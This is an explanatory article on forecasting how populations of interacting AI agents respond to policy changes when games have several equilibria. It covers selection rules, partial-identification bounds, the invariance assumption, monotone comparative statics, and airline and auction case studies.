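# Predicting how interacting AI agents respond to policy changes when equilibria are not unique

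## Why can one policy change have several possible outcomes?

Game theory studies decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Economists and computer scientists use it to predict how firms, bidders or computer programs will behave, and how that behaviour will change when someone alters a price or a rule. Predicting the change becomes hard when the same situation can support more than one settled pattern of behaviour. After a policy change, the group may keep its old pattern or move to a different one, and the payoffs alone may not determine which.

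The problem now arises for AI agents, programs that pursue a goal on a user's behalf over many steps with little supervision. At the end of June 2026, the cryptocurrency exchange OKX was launching a marketplace where such agents hire and pay each other on their own, according to PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026). In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect a vast economy of agents to emerge without anyone designing it, and to run too fast for humans to oversee directly. Operators and regulators of such markets will want counterfactual forecasts, which predict what would happen under a policy that is not currently in force.

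### Best responses and equilibria

A game consists of agents, the actions available to each, and a payoff for each agent that depends on what everyone does. The payoff is a number that measures how well an outcome serves the agent's goal. An agent's best response is the action that maximizes its payoff, given the others' actions. In a Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, every agent is playing a best response, so none can gain by changing only its own action. The definition doesn't specify how the agents got there, and a group can do worse in one equilibrium than in another.

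Several equilibria are common in games with strategic complements, where an action becomes more attractive as others take it. Vives (2007), in *Games of Strategic Complementarities*, gives technology adoption, bank runs and currency crises as examples. Games with strategic substitutes, where an action becomes less attractive as others take it, can also have several equilibria. For example, when a market can support only one of two firms, each firm does best to enter if the other stays out and to stay out if the other enters. The two equilibria have the same number of entrants but differ in which firm enters.

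### The joining example

Suppose a very large number of identical agents each decide whether to join a platform. Let n be the share that joins and c the net cost of joining, which is the fee and the trouble of connecting minus any benefit that does not depend on the others. An agent that joins gets a payoff of n − c, and one that stays out gets 0. Each agent is too small for its own choice to affect n. Vives uses almost the same game to model technology adoption, and Yildiz's MIT lecture notes, *Global Games*, include a version in which the agents are investors.

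If nobody is on the platform, an agent that joined alone would get −c, which is a loss whenever c is positive, so "none join" is an equilibrium. If everyone is on the platform, each agent gets 1 − c, which is more than 0 whenever c is below 1, so "all join" is also an equilibrium. In an equilibrium where only some agents join, some must be willing to join and others willing to stay out. Since the agents are identical, joining must yield exactly zero, which happens at n = c.

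The third equilibrium, n = c, is unstable. If c is 0.7 and 71 per cent of agents join instead of 70, joining has a payoff of 0.01, so outsiders join. Each arrival makes joining more attractive, and the share climbs to 1. If only 69 per cent join, joining loses 0.01, so members leave and the share falls to 0. The third equilibrium therefore serves mainly as a tipping point between the two stable ones. These results hold only if c is between 0 and 1. If the cost is negative, an agent should join whatever the others do, and if it is above 1, the agent should always stay out.

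Now the operator cuts c from 0.7 to 0.4. The payoff from joining changes as follows.

| Share that joins | Payoff from joining at c = 0.7 | Payoff from joining at c = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| 0.4 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

If nobody had joined at the old cost, an agent that joins alone after the cut loses 0.4 instead of 0.7. It still does better by staying out, as does every other agent in the same position, so nobody joining remains an equilibrium. Everyone joining is also an equilibrium, since each agent then gets 0.6 and none gains by leaving. The cut raises the payoff from joining at every possible share and lowers the tipping point from 70 to 40 per cent, but both stable outcomes remain. Whether the lower tipping point changes the outcome depends on what the agents expect of each other and on how they reached their current state.

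### What settles the choice between equilibria

A selection rule determines which equilibrium the agents play. It may be deterministic ("the agents always play the equilibrium with the highest payoffs") or random ("with probability 0.3, they all join"). De Paula (2012), in *Econometric Analysis of Games with Multiple Equilibria*, calls a model without a selection rule "incomplete" because it allows several outcomes for the same payoffs and doesn't determine which one occurs.

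Several rules could predict which equilibrium agents will play, but they disagree in the joining example. Under payoff dominance, agents play the equilibrium that gives every one of them more than any other does. That is "all join" at either cost, so the cut should change nothing because everyone should already have joined. An empty platform before the cut would contradict this prediction. Under risk dominance, agents take the action that is best if they expect the others to split evenly. An agent that expects half the others to join will join when c is below one half, so the platform should be empty at 0.7 and full at 0.4. The theory of global games, in which each agent sees a slightly noisy private signal of the cost, leads to the same threshold. Theories of learning give more weight to history, and in some of them a group that starts at "none join" can stay there for a very long time.

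De Paula quotes a more sceptical view from the game theorist Roger Myerson, that anything that draws the players' attention to one equilibrium may lead them all to expect it, and so to bring it about. On that view, which equilibrium occurs depends on psychology and culture. For agents that run on language models, the nearest counterparts are presumably their training data and instructions, neither of which appears in n − c. The publicity around a fee cut could therefore matter as much as its size. De Paula notes that other economists are less pessimistic and regard efficient or risk-dominant equilibria as more likely than the rest.

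### Prices, rules and model updates

A fee cut is one kind of policy change, or intervention. In *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games*, Kline and Tamer (2024) list what an analyst can change in a "what if" question about a game: the number of decision makers, their possible actions, their payoffs, the circumstances that affect those payoffs, and the solution concept, which is the assumption that links payoffs to behaviour. For AI agents, it helps to sort interventions into those that change payoffs, those that change actions or information, and those that change the agents themselves.

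A price change alters payoffs but leaves the agents and their options the same. In Kline and Tamer's notation, a subsidy or tax adds an amount to an agent's payoff for a given action, positive for a subsidy and negative for a tax.

A new rule changes what agents may do or what they know. A ban removes an action. A disclosure rule might require the platform to publish n every hour, which doesn't change the payoffs but may change what agents expect. The effect of any other policy also depends on what agents know about it. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) separates interventions that agents can take into account when they choose their strategies ("pre-policy") from interventions that come too late for that ("post-policy"). To forecast the effect of a pre-policy intervention, we change the game and then solve it. For a post-policy intervention, we solve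 the original game and then make the change while holding the agents' strategies fixed. Because a game may have several equilibria, Hammond, Fox and colleagues ask whether an effect holds in all of them. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the framework to interventions that only some agents see.

In the joining example, suppose the operator privately tells one agent that the cost is now 0.4 for everybody. The agent has no reason to expect others to join, and it would still lose 0.4 by joining alone, so it stays out. Every agent would stay out even if the operator privately told them all, as long as each believed that only it knew. A public announcement of the cut at least gives each agent a reason to think that others may be reconsidering.

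A model update replaces the players. In *Project Swap* (2026), Anthropic had agents running on its Claude models trade books on behalf of its employees, then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with other models and other instructions. The choice of model affected an agent's negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. The company's earlier marketplace experiment, *Project Deal*, also varied the population, with two markets run entirely on the Opus model and two on a mixture of Opus and Haiku. These experiments are evidence that new players can change results, but neither was a coordination game like the joining example, so they do not show a group moving from one equilibrium to another. An update could cause such a move even if it left n − c, and therefore all three equilibria, unchanged. An empty platform could fill if the new agents predict that others will join, where the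 old agents predicted that others would stay out.

Real events often combine these kinds of change. A new model that is also cheaper to run changes the players and the payoffs at once, so it would be a mistake to attribute the whole result to the lower cost.

### Set, point and probability

A forecaster who faces several equilibria can answer in different forms, and each form can fail in its own way.

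A set forecast lists every outcome that the theory allows. In the joining example at c = 0.4, the set is 0, 40 and 100 per cent, or just 0 and 100 per cent if the forecaster discards the unstable equilibrium. The forecast is wrong if the platform settles at 80 per cent. Choosing a different equilibrium could not explain that result, so either the model has the wrong payoffs or the agents are not in equilibrium. A set can also be so wide that it is always right, such as "somewhere between 0 and 100 per cent". Bounds on a policy's effect are set forecasts too, and they are more useful when they are narrower.

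A point forecast names one outcome, such as "everyone joins", and is wrong if anything else happens. It is the easiest kind of forecast to refute, but also the hardest to learn from because a miss doesn't show which assumption was wrong. If nobody joins, the forecaster may have had the payoffs right but the selection rule wrong, or the real cost may not have been 0.4.

A probability forecast might give a 70 per cent chance that everyone joins a platform and a 30 per cent chance that nobody does. One platform's result cannot refute it, because either outcome was reasonably likely. Testing the forecast requires many comparable, independent platforms. Out of 100, about 70 should fill up, give or take five or so, and a count of 40 would clearly contradict the forecast. If the platforms all serve copies of the same language model reading the same news, their results may not be independent. They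 may all fill up or all stay empty, in which case 100 results provide little more evidence than one.

The forms can also combine. Kline and Tamer argue that the natural forecast in such games is a probability distribution over sets. Suppose the operator knows only that the net cost after the cut is equally likely to be anywhere between −0.1 and 0.9. There is a 0.1 probability that the cost is negative, in which case everyone joins, and a 0.9 probability that it is positive, in which case both stable outcomes remain possible. The chance that everyone joins is therefore between 0.1 and 1, and only a selection rule can narrow that range. The operator has a probability distribution for the cost but not for which stable outcome is selected, and it would be a mistake to assume an even split merely because there are two outcomes. In practice the analyst must also estimate the payoffs from limited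 data, which Kline and Tamer treat as adding further layers of uncertainty.

### Why past data can mislead

An operator's past records may not be enough to predict how agents will respond to a new cost. Suppose the cost varied between 0.6 and 0.9 over the past year and nobody ever joined. A regression of the share that joined on the cost would predict that nobody joins at 0.4, and the prediction would look precise because the outcome never varied. But agents that never join at any positive cost would have produced the same records as agents that join as soon as the cost drops below one half. The year's data come from one equilibrium, and another year at the same costs would add no information about the other. De Paula cites a similar remark by the economists Berry, Pakes and Ostrovsky that data can be used to identify which equilibrium people played in the past, but not which one would follow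 a new policy.

Pooling many platforms creates a different problem, because the regression averages over full and empty ones. If 30 per cent of the platforms that charge a certain cost are full and the rest are empty, the regression gives an expected share of 0.3. That is the correct average, but each platform's actual share is either 0 or 1.

*A Decomposition Approach to Counterfactual Analysis in Game-Theoretic Models* (Canen and Song, 2020) formally states conditions under which extrapolation from past data works. The policy must change only something in the payoffs that all players can observe, and must keep it within the range that the data cover. If there are several equilibria, the selection rule must also be invariant, meaning that if the same equilibrium actions are available at a given cost before and after the policy, the agents must choose among them with the same probabilities.

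In the joining example, the conditions mean that an operator who plans to charge 0.4 should check how many of the other platforms already charging 0.4 are full. This is sound advice if the choice of equilibrium depends only on the current charge, but not if history matters. A platform that opened at 0.4 and one that cut its charge to 0.4 after a year empty have identical payoffs but may be in different equilibria. Canen and Song consider invariance reasonable for small changes and mention studies of changes of 10 to 15 per cent, whereas the cut from 0.7 to 0.4 is more than 40 per cent. When a policy may take conditions outside the range of the data, they offer an interval whose width is the probability that it does. For the operator whose records stop at 0.6, that probability is 1, so the interval runs from "none join" to "all join".

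Extrapolation worked better in a real case, the repeal of the Wright Amendment, a US law that restricted routes from Dallas Love Field airport until 2014. In 2009, Ciliberto and Tamer studied the repeal with a model that allowed for every equilibrium, and reported the highest entry probabilities consistent with it. Canen and Song instead extrapolated from data from before the repeal and compared their predictions with what the airlines then did. The predictions performed well for Southwest and United. This is encouraging, but it is only one repeal, and airline entry in their model is a game of substitutes, so it lacks the tendency for either everyone or no one to join that makes the joining example so hard to extrapolate.

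Canen and Song's approach excludes policies that change the available actions or the set of players, a limit that matters more for AI agents than for airlines. Past behaviour gives no direct estimate of how agents would respond to a ban on something they now do, and a model update introduces players whose behaviour the old records don't cover.

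## What can be forecast without knowing which equilibrium will be played?

A forecaster who doesn't know which equilibrium the agents will play can still put bounds on an outcome, such as the share of agents that join. The bounds are the lowest and highest values of that outcome across all the equilibria that exist after the policy change. If the forecaster has the payoffs right and the agents are in equilibrium, the outcome must lie within these bounds.

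Bounds on a policy's effect also depend on what is known about play before the change. The smallest possible effect is the lowest share after the change minus the highest share before it. The largest is the highest share after minus the lowest share before. In the joining example, "none join" and "all join" are both equilibria at a cost of 0.7 and at a cost of 0.4. If the operator has no record of play at either cost, the effect of the cut could be as low as 0 − 1 = −1 or as high as 1 − 0 = 1, so the bounds rule out nothing. If the operator saw that nobody joined at 0.7, the effect lies in [0, 1], and if everyone joined, it lies in [−1, 0].

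The bounds include a case that may seem absurd, in which all agents leave a full platform after the cost falls. They include it because "none join" is still an equilibrium at a cost of 0.4, and the definition of equilibrium doesn't restrict how agents move from one equilibrium to another. Ruling it out requires a further assumption about how agents adjust.

A deeper cut that lowers the net cost to −0.1 makes "all join" the only equilibrium, so the forecast is a single point. If the platform was empty before, the effect is exactly 1. An operator that can afford to make joining worthwhile for a lone agent can therefore forecast the outcome without knowing the selection rule.

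### From one platform to many

Suppose a policy applies to 100 separate markets, each with its own platform and cost of joining. After the policy, the cost is negative in 20 markets, where all agents join, and above 1 in 30 markets, where all stay out. In the other 50, the cost is between 0 and 1, and either outcome is possible. Total participation is therefore between 20 and 70 per cent. If λ is the share of those 50 markets where agents join, participation is 0.2 + 0.5λ, but the forecaster doesn't know λ. The width of the interval, 50 points, is the share of markets with more than one stable equilibrium, and measuring the costs more precisely would not reduce it.

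Econometricians say a quantity is partially identified when the model and the data narrow it to a set of values but do not determine which one is correct. Bounds on the quantity are "sharp" if the assumptions allow every value between them, so tighter bounds would require further assumptions. *Counterfactual prediction in complete information games* (Jun and Pinkse, 2020) derives sharp bounds for games in which players choose among discrete actions, know each other's payoffs and do not randomize. In an earlier talk on the same work, Pinkse and Jun (2016) pointed out that the forecast generally remains a set even if the analyst knows the payoffs completely.

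### When the payoffs are uncertain too

In practice, nobody hands the forecaster a list of the 20 markets where agents must join. Kline and Tamer start from payoffs that the analyst has estimated from data, often only up to a range, and build the forecast in steps:

1. Pick one set of payoff parameters that the data do not rule out, such as a figure for how much a rival's entry reduces a firm's profit. Apply the policy change to the payoffs.
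2. Simulate many markets by drawing the parts of the payoffs that the analyst can't observe.
3. For each simulated market, find all the equilibria and every mixture of them, since a random selection rule could produce any mixture.
4. Count the markets where the outcome of interest must arise, because it occurs in every equilibrium, and the markets where it could arise, because it occurs in at least one.
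5. Repeat this for every set of parameters that fits the data, and keep the lowest "must" share and the highest "could" share.
6. Widen the result to allow for the limited size of the sample.

In the example of 100 markets, step 4 gives bounds of 20 and 70 per cent, and the later steps can only widen them. The method assumes that the estimated payoffs still apply after the policy, except where the policy changes them, but it doesn't restrict the selection rule, which may differ between markets and may change when the policy arrives. Kline and Tamer also let the analyst use a different solution concept after the policy. Agents who have played the same game for years may have reached a Nash equilibrium, but they may not reach one at first under a new rule.

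They applied the method to small to medium-sized US air routes among the 100 busiest airports at the end of 2023. The model has two players, low-cost carriers and all other airlines, and each decides whether to serve a route. The intervals below are their estimates, as percentages of routes, and do not account for sampling error.

| Scenario | Neither serves the route | Both serve it |
|---|---|---|
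| No change | 6.2 to 25.9 | 27.0 to 52.4 |
| Low-cost carriers removed | 9.3 to 34.7 | 0 |
| Other airlines removed | 23.6 to 64.0 | 0 |
| Entry made more profitable for low-cost carriers | 3.0 to 17.4 | 40.0 to 71.4 |
| Entry made more profitable for other airlines | 1.4 to 12.1 | 32.8 to 57.8 |
| Observed in the data | 16.1 | 39.4 |

The "no change" row is a useful check on how much the model can predict. With no policy change, many standard models would reproduce the observed 16.1 per cent. Here the interval runs from about 6 to 26 per cent, because the payoffs are uncertain and the calculation lets the airlines switch equilibrium even without a policy change.

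### When the forecaster doesn't know what the agents know

Agents may also act on information that the forecaster can't see, which can widen the bounds even when there is only one agent and equilibrium selection doesn't arise. Suppose a platform is equally likely to be good, which makes joining worth 1, or bad, which makes it worth 0. When joining costs 0.5, the operator observes that an agent joins half the time. The agent may know whether the platform is good. Or it may get only a faint hint that moves the probability of a good platform to 51 or 49 per cent, and join when the hint is favourable. The operator would see the same record in either case. If the cost rises to 0.6, the well-informed agent still joins half the time, but the agent with the faint hint never joins, because even after a favourable hint it expects to lose 0.09. The operator can therefore forecast only that the agent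 will join between 0 and 50 per cent of the time.

*Counterfactuals with Latent Information* (Bergemann, Brooks and Morris, 2022) gives a general method for such cases. It considers every information structure (an account of who knows what) that could have produced the observed behaviour, and derives what each implies for the new game. Although there are infinitely many such structures, finitely many linear inequalities describe the whole set of forecasts when the numbers of players, actions and possible states of the world are finite.

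The method assumes that the policy change affects neither the probabilities of the different states nor the agents' information about them. A fee change can satisfy this assumption, but a disclosure rule or a new search tool can't, because these change what agents know. The bounds widen when the observed behaviour is compatible with very different levels of knowledge, as in the example. Records of behaviour at several different costs would narrow them, because at some cost a poorly informed agent and a well-informed one would behave differently.

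### When agents are only close to their best responses

The bounds so far rely on agents choosing exact best responses. *Robust Multi-agent Counterfactual Prediction* (Peysakhovich, Kroer and Lerer, 2019) relaxes this requirement. It starts from a log of actions, such as bids in an auction, without the private valuations behind them. The usual approach infers each bidder's valuation by treating the bid as a best response, then solves for the equilibrium under the new rules. The paper instead uses approximate equilibria, in which no agent could gain more than a small amount ε by changing its action.

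For each logged action, the analyst looks for a valuation that puts the action within ε of a best response under the old rules, and a new action that is within ε of a best response under the new rules given the same valuation. Many combinations usually qualify. Those with the lowest and highest revenue, or whatever other outcome the analyst cares about, give the pessimistic and optimistic forecasts. A positive ε allows for small mistakes by the agents and small errors in the analyst's description of the payoffs. The agents' underlying preferences must stay the same when the rules change, but the available actions can differ, so the method can handle a new auction format.

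In their auction test, they simulated 1,000 bids from an auction with two bidders in which the winner pays its own bid. Valuations were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and in equilibrium each bidder bids half its valuation. They then forecast revenue for other auctions, including ones with more bidders and ones where the winner pays the second-highest bid or a minimum price, whichever is higher. Even with ε at 0.01, about 4 per cent of the winner's average gain, the bounds on revenue were wide, and much wider than the statistical error.

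This is because a bidder near its best bid loses very little by bidding somewhat less. Its loss grows with the square of the reduction, while revenue falls in direct proportion to it. Peysakhovich and colleagues estimate that underbidding in the new auction could lower revenue by about the square root of 2ε, which is 0.14 when ε is 0.01, compared with average revenue of a third in the original auction. Mistaken inferences about the valuations could lower the forecast by a similar amount again. Forecasts for raising the minimum price were robust, but those for lowering it were not.

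They also studied two ways of assigning three students to three schools. The Boston mechanism gives as many students as possible their first choice, then as many as possible their second. A student who fears missing out on a popular school may therefore list a safer one first. Under random serial dictatorship, students choose in a random order from the schools that remain, so choosing honestly is always the best strategy. In the simulation, all three students ranked the schools in the same order and valued them at 5, 4 and 0.

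When the data came from the Boston mechanism, the forecast gain in truthful reporting from a switch to serial dictatorship ranged from 0 to 26 per cent, even for a small ε. The records could not show whether a student who listed the second school first was playing safe or really preferred it. Forecasts for the opposite switch had much tighter bounds, because honest rankings reveal preferences directly. An operator that expects to change its rules later will therefore learn more from records made under rules that reward honest reports.

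### What the bounds cost to compute

Finding every equilibrium can take a lot of computation. Kline and Tamer reduce the work by using correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, each agent receives a recommended action from a common source, as drivers do from a traffic light, and no agent gains by departing from its recommendation while the others follow theirs. Every mixture of Nash equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium, so bounds that hold for all correlated equilibria also hold for these mixtures, though they may be wider than necessary. A computer can find the bounds by linear programming, a standard method for maximizing a weighted sum under linear constraints. In the airline study, the results were almost identical to those from Nash equilibria without randomization. After the payoffs had been estimated, all the calculations took less than an hour on a mid-range consumer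 computer. Games with strategic complements can also require less computation, because the two extremal equilibria are often enough to give the bounds.

The approximate equilibria are harder to search. Peysakhovich and colleagues prove that computing their bounds exactly is NP-hard even with two data points, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem. As a practical alternative, they adapt fictitious play, in which each simulated player repeatedly responds to the others' past choices. In their version, each player picks the response within ε of the best that lowers the forecast most for the pessimistic bound, or raises it most for the optimistic bound.

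The procedure is not guaranteed to settle down. If it does, the result is an approximate equilibrium that no single player's change could make more extreme, though a coordinated change by several players might. The computed interval can therefore be too narrow, which is dangerous for anyone relying on the worst case. Running the search from many starting points would reduce this risk but not remove it.

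### Choosing one number inside the bounds

A budget or a capacity plan may need a single figure. Jun and Pinkse compare four ways to choose one:

- the midpoint of the bounds;
- a Dirichlet-based prior, which places a probability distribution over the unknown selection probabilities;
- maximum entropy, which picks the most evenly spread probabilities that fit what the analyst knows;
- a minimax rule, which limits the worst-case error, combined with a constraint on entropy.

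They conclude that maximum entropy is "the least of several evils", which is not high praise.

The 100 markets show a reason to be lukewarm about maximum entropy. With no other information, it gives "none join" and "all join" equal chances in each undecided market, so expected participation is 45 per cent, the same as the midpoint of the bounds. But suppose one platform has a cost of 0.4 and the forecaster also counts the unstable equilibrium, where 40 per cent join. Giving the three outcomes equal chances lowers that platform's expected share from 50 per cent to 47, although the forecaster has no new evidence about the agents. A number chosen this way is a convention, so anyone who publishes it should also publish the bounds.

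Another approach discards some of the payoff estimates. When many parameter values fit the data equally well, Canen and Song (2021), in *Counterfactual Analysis under Partial Identification Using Locally Robust Refinement*, keep those whose forecasts change least when the selection rule changes slightly. In an entry game, these are the values that make multiple equilibria as rare as possible. The forecasts are more stable, but nothing in the data suggests that the retained values are closer to the truth than the discarded ones.

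### Assuming that the selection rule stays the same

Past behaviour is more informative for narrowing the bounds if the policy doesn't change the selection rule. Canen and Song's invariance condition is that agents choose among the same equilibria with the same probabilities as before. If half of the comparable undecided markets filled up in the past, then λ is 0.5 under invariance, and the forecast for the 100 markets narrows from between 20 and 70 per cent to 45 per cent.

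If invariance fails, the forecast error is the share of markets with several equilibria times the change in λ. If 70 per cent of these markets fill up after the policy, participation is 55 per cent and the forecast is 10 percentage points too low. If none of them filled up in the past and all of them do after the policy, the forecast is 20 per cent and actual participation is 70 per cent.

Canen and Song tested such failures in simulations of two firms deciding whether to enter a market. Before the policy, when the market could support either firm but not both, each was equally likely to be the one that entered. After the policy, the first firm always entered in those cases. The correct forecast could then fall outside their bounds. This happened most readily with small policy changes, though the forecast missed the bounds only slightly. The bounds widen only as the policy moves payoffs beyond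 the range of the data, so they are still very narrow after a small change. With larger changes, the correct forecast often fell back inside them. When the selection rule changed only mildly and few markets had several equilibria, the error stayed below 3 percentage points.

The repeal of the Wright Amendment allows a comparison of forecasts with real outcomes. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of Dallas Love Field routes that each airline served. The first column gives the range between Canen and Song's two estimates, which rely on invariance and use data from before the repeal. The second gives Ciliberto and Tamer's maximum, which allows for any equilibrium.

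| Airline | Forecast under invariance | Maximum over all equilibria | Actual change by 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | −3 to 13 | 46 | −4 |
| Delta | −2 to 17 | 50 | 46 |
| Southwest | 45 to 51 | 47 | 47 |
| United | −1 to 4 | 15 | 0 |

The invariance forecasts were close for Southwest and United, but for Delta even the higher estimate was less than half of the actual rise. Delta's rise was within its predicted maximum, but the maximum for American was almost the same, and American slightly reduced its service. Canen and Song suggest that Delta may have changed for other reasons, including its takeover of Northwest Airlines, or that the definition of a route, which counts connecting flights, may have distorted the comparison. A change in the selection rule would look much the same in these data, so the error for Delta doesn't show which assumption failed.

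The invariance assumption is the weak point of this approach because payoffs don't determine whether it holds and earlier records can't test it. Publicity around a fee cut could break it, and a model update threatens it more directly by replacing the agents whose choices produced the records.

A forecaster can assume that invariance holds only approximately. If half of the undecided markets filled up in the past, the forecaster could assume that the new share will be within 20 points of that, or between 30 and 70 per cent. Participation would then be between 35 and 55 per cent. The 20-point margin is a judgement, but readers can see it and substitute their own.

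### When wide bounds are enough for a decision

A wide forecast is sometimes enough to make a decision. An operator that breaks even at 15 per cent participation can go ahead with the policy for the 100 markets, because the worst case is 20 per cent. One that needs 80 per cent should look for another policy, because the best case is 70 per cent. Only an operator whose break-even point lies between 20 and 70 per cent needs to know more about equilibrium selection.

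The same reasoning can rank two policies. Suppose a larger subsidy would make joining the best action in 75 of the markets, whatever others do. Participation would then be at least 75 per cent, which is higher than the original policy's best case, so the larger subsidy achieves higher participation under any selection rule. This comparison does not establish whether the extra participation is worth the cost of the subsidy.

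The airline intervals support a similar comparison. In the data, 16.1 per cent of routes had no service. If entry were more profitable for the other airlines, that share would be at most 12.1 per cent, or 12.5 per cent after allowing for sampling error. If entry were more profitable for low-cost carriers, it could be as high as 17.4 per cent. Within Kline and Tamer's model, only the policy that favours the other airlines guarantees fewer unserved routes. Removing those airlines would raise the share to at least 23.6 per cent, or at least 19.1 per cent after the same allowance.

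When the intervals overlap, the forecaster can choose the policy with the better worst case. This rule is cautious, and can reject a policy because of an equilibrium that agents are very unlikely to play. It also helps to ask whether the extremes of the two intervals could occur together. Suppose a subsidy moves 10 of the 50 undecided markets into the group that must join, which changes the interval from 20–70 to 30–70 per cent. Subtracting one interval from the other gives an effect anywhere between a 40-point fall in participation and a 50-point rise. But the 40-point fall would require the other 40 undecided markets to be full without the subsidy and empty with it. If each of those markets would play the same equilibrium with or without the subsidy, it raises participation by between 0 and 10 points.

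## When is the direction of the response certain?

A forecaster may be able to predict which way a policy will move behaviour without being able to predict how far. The theory of monotone comparative statics gives conditions under which encouraging an action leads to equilibria with at least as much of it. Vives and Vravosinos (2024), in *Strategic complementarity in games*, trace the theory to work by the mathematician Donald Topkis in the late 1970s, which economists took up over the following decade. Its results are strongest in games with strategic complements.

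### Two conditions on incentives

Suppose each agent chooses a single number, such as a price, or 0 for staying out and 1 for joining. The theory then needs two conditions:

- an agent gains more from raising its action when the others' actions are higher;
- the policy increases every agent's gain from raising its action, whatever the others do.

Let π be an agent's payoff, a its own action, b another agent's action and t the strength of the policy. If payoffs are smooth, the first condition, strategic complementarity, is ∂²π/∂a∂b ≥ 0, and the second is ∂²π/∂a∂t ≥ 0. The joining example meets both, because the gain from joining is n − c, which rises when a larger share n joins or the operator cuts the cost c.

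An agent may also choose several things at once, such as how many listings to post and how much to spend promoting them. For the theory to apply, these choices must reinforce each other, so that posting more listings makes promotion more worthwhile. Economists call a game supermodular if it has both this property and strategic complementarity and meets some technical conditions, which hold when actions have upper and lower limits and payoffs are continuous. Actions can be all-or-nothing, and payoffs need not have the smooth, single-peaked shape that much of economics assumes.

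In 1994, Paul Milgrom and Chris Shannon showed that a forecaster can determine the direction of the response by knowing which actions agents prefer, even without knowing how strongly. Their version requires that an agent who prefers the higher of two actions when others do little still prefers it when others do more, and that the policy does not reverse such a preference.

Whether a real interaction has complements is an empirical question, and the answer can differ between participants in the same market. Vives and Vravosinos cite a study of Belgian manufacturers that found strong complementarity in pricing among large firms and none among small ones.

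### Finding the lowest and highest equilibria

Suppose the agents in the joining example now differ. A fifth are enthusiasts, whose net cost is 0.8 below the standard, and another fifth are reluctant, with a net cost 0.5 above it. The operator again cuts the standard cost from 0.7 to 0.4.

| Group | Share of agents | Net cost before | Net cost after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | 20% | −0.1 | −0.4 |
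| Standard | 60% | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Reluctant | 20% | 1.2 | 0.9 |

Suppose that, before the cut, everyone starts on the platform and all agents repeatedly choose their best responses. The reluctant agents leave, because even a full platform is worth only 1 to them and costs 1.2. That leaves 80 per cent, which is enough to keep the standard group, so the process stops. If the platform starts empty instead, the enthusiasts join, which brings the share to 20 per cent, and nobody else follows. The two stopping points, 20 and 80 per cent, are the extremal equilibria.

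The same procedure works in any supermodular game. If everyone starts at the highest action, the first round of best responses can't raise anyone's action. Under complementarity, lower actions by others never make an agent want to do more, so no later round raises actions either. Since actions can't fall below their minimum, the process settles at an equilibrium. This is the highest equilibrium, because agents in any equilibrium do no more than the maximum, so their best responses are no higher than those in the first round, and the same comparison holds in every later round. Starting from the lowest action gives the lowest equilibrium by the same argument.

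*Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1990) proved that these two equilibria also bound what agents could do under several weaker assumptions. One is that agents avoid actions that are worse than some alternative whatever the others do, and expect the others to do the same. Another is correlated equilibrium, so the computational shortcut that Kline and Tamer use doesn't widen the range of actions in a supermodular game. Equilibria in which agents randomize also lie between the extremal ones. *Monotone Comparative Statics without Lattices* (Che, Kim and Kojima, 2019) proves this without requiring payoffs to be continuous.

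The policy can't lower either extremal equilibrium. If we run the procedure again from the top with the new payoffs, every best response is at least as high as it was in the same round before, so the process can't end lower. The same is true from the bottom. In the example, a full platform now stays full because the reluctant agents pay 0.9 for something worth 1, so the highest equilibrium rises from 80 to 100 per cent. The lowest stays at 20 per cent because the standard group still needs 40 per cent participation.

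### What the theorem leaves open

With identical agents, the theorem is true but not very informative, because "none join" and "all join" are the extremal equilibria both before and after the cut. Only the unstable equilibrium moves, and it falls from 70 per cent to 40 even though the cut makes joining more attractive. Milgrom and Roberts warn that the bounds are this wide in some games, where the lowest and highest possible actions are both equilibria.

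In other games the bounds coincide. Milgrom and Roberts show that when sellers of competing products set prices, there is only one equilibrium under several standard demand models. If one seller's costs rise, every seller's price rises, and this forecast requires no assumption about equilibrium selection.

When several equilibria remain, the theorem compares the sets of equilibria before and after the policy, but it doesn't connect the equilibrium played before to the one played after. Che and colleagues use the weak set order, which requires every old equilibrium to have a new one at least as high, and every new equilibrium to have an old one at least as low. The joining example meets both conditions even with its unstable equilibrium included, because the old one at 70 per cent has "all join" above it and the new one at 40 per cent has "none join" below it. But these conditions don't rule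 out a group moving from "all join" to "none join" after the cut, which is the perverse case that the bounds under arbitrary selection had to include.

The theorem doesn't give the size of the effect either. Suppose each agent chooses how much to use a platform, from 0 to 1, and its best response is 0.2 plus 0.6 times the average use. In equilibrium, average use is 0.5. A policy that adds 0.1 to every best response raises the average to 0.75, because each agent's increase encourages the others. If the best response were instead 0.4 plus 0.2 times the average, use would also start at 0.5, but the same policy would raise it only to 0.625. Vives gives a general formula for a small change around a stable equilibrium, in which the total effect is the direct effect divided by 1 − r, where r is the slope of the best response. The multiplier is 2.5 in the first case and 1.25 in the second, and observing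 average use of 0.5 before the policy isn't enough to tell which applies.

The size of the response may also depend on when someone measures it. *Comparative Statics with Adjustment Costs and the Le Chatelier Principle* (2025) shows that, under complementarity assumptions like Milgrom and Shannon's, choices respond more in the long run than in the short run if adjustment is costly. An operator that measures the response a week after a price change could therefore get the direction right but underestimate the long-run size.

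### If agents adapt from where they were

To rule out the perverse case, we need an assumption about how agents reach the new equilibrium. *Comparative Statics by Adaptive Dynamics and the Correspondence Principle* (Echenique, 2002) assumes that play starts at the old equilibrium and that agents then adapt to what others have been doing.

In the simplest version, each agent repeatedly chooses its best response to what the others did in the previous round. At the old equilibrium, every agent was doing what was best for it. The policy raises best responses, so in the first round each agent does the same or more. In the second round, each agent faces others who are doing the same or more, so under complementarity its own action can't fall. The same reasoning applies to every later round, and actions rise until they reach an equilibrium at least as high as the old one. The result extends to other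 forms of learning, including fictitious play.

For a full platform with identical agents, the bounds under arbitrary selection allowed the cut to have any effect between −1 and 0. If agents adapt from the old equilibrium, the effect is 0 and the platform stays full. An empty platform likewise stays empty. A platform exactly at the old unstable equilibrium, a share of 70 per cent, would fill up because the payoff from joining at that share is now 0.3. The share therefore rises, although the cut lowers the unstable equilibrium.

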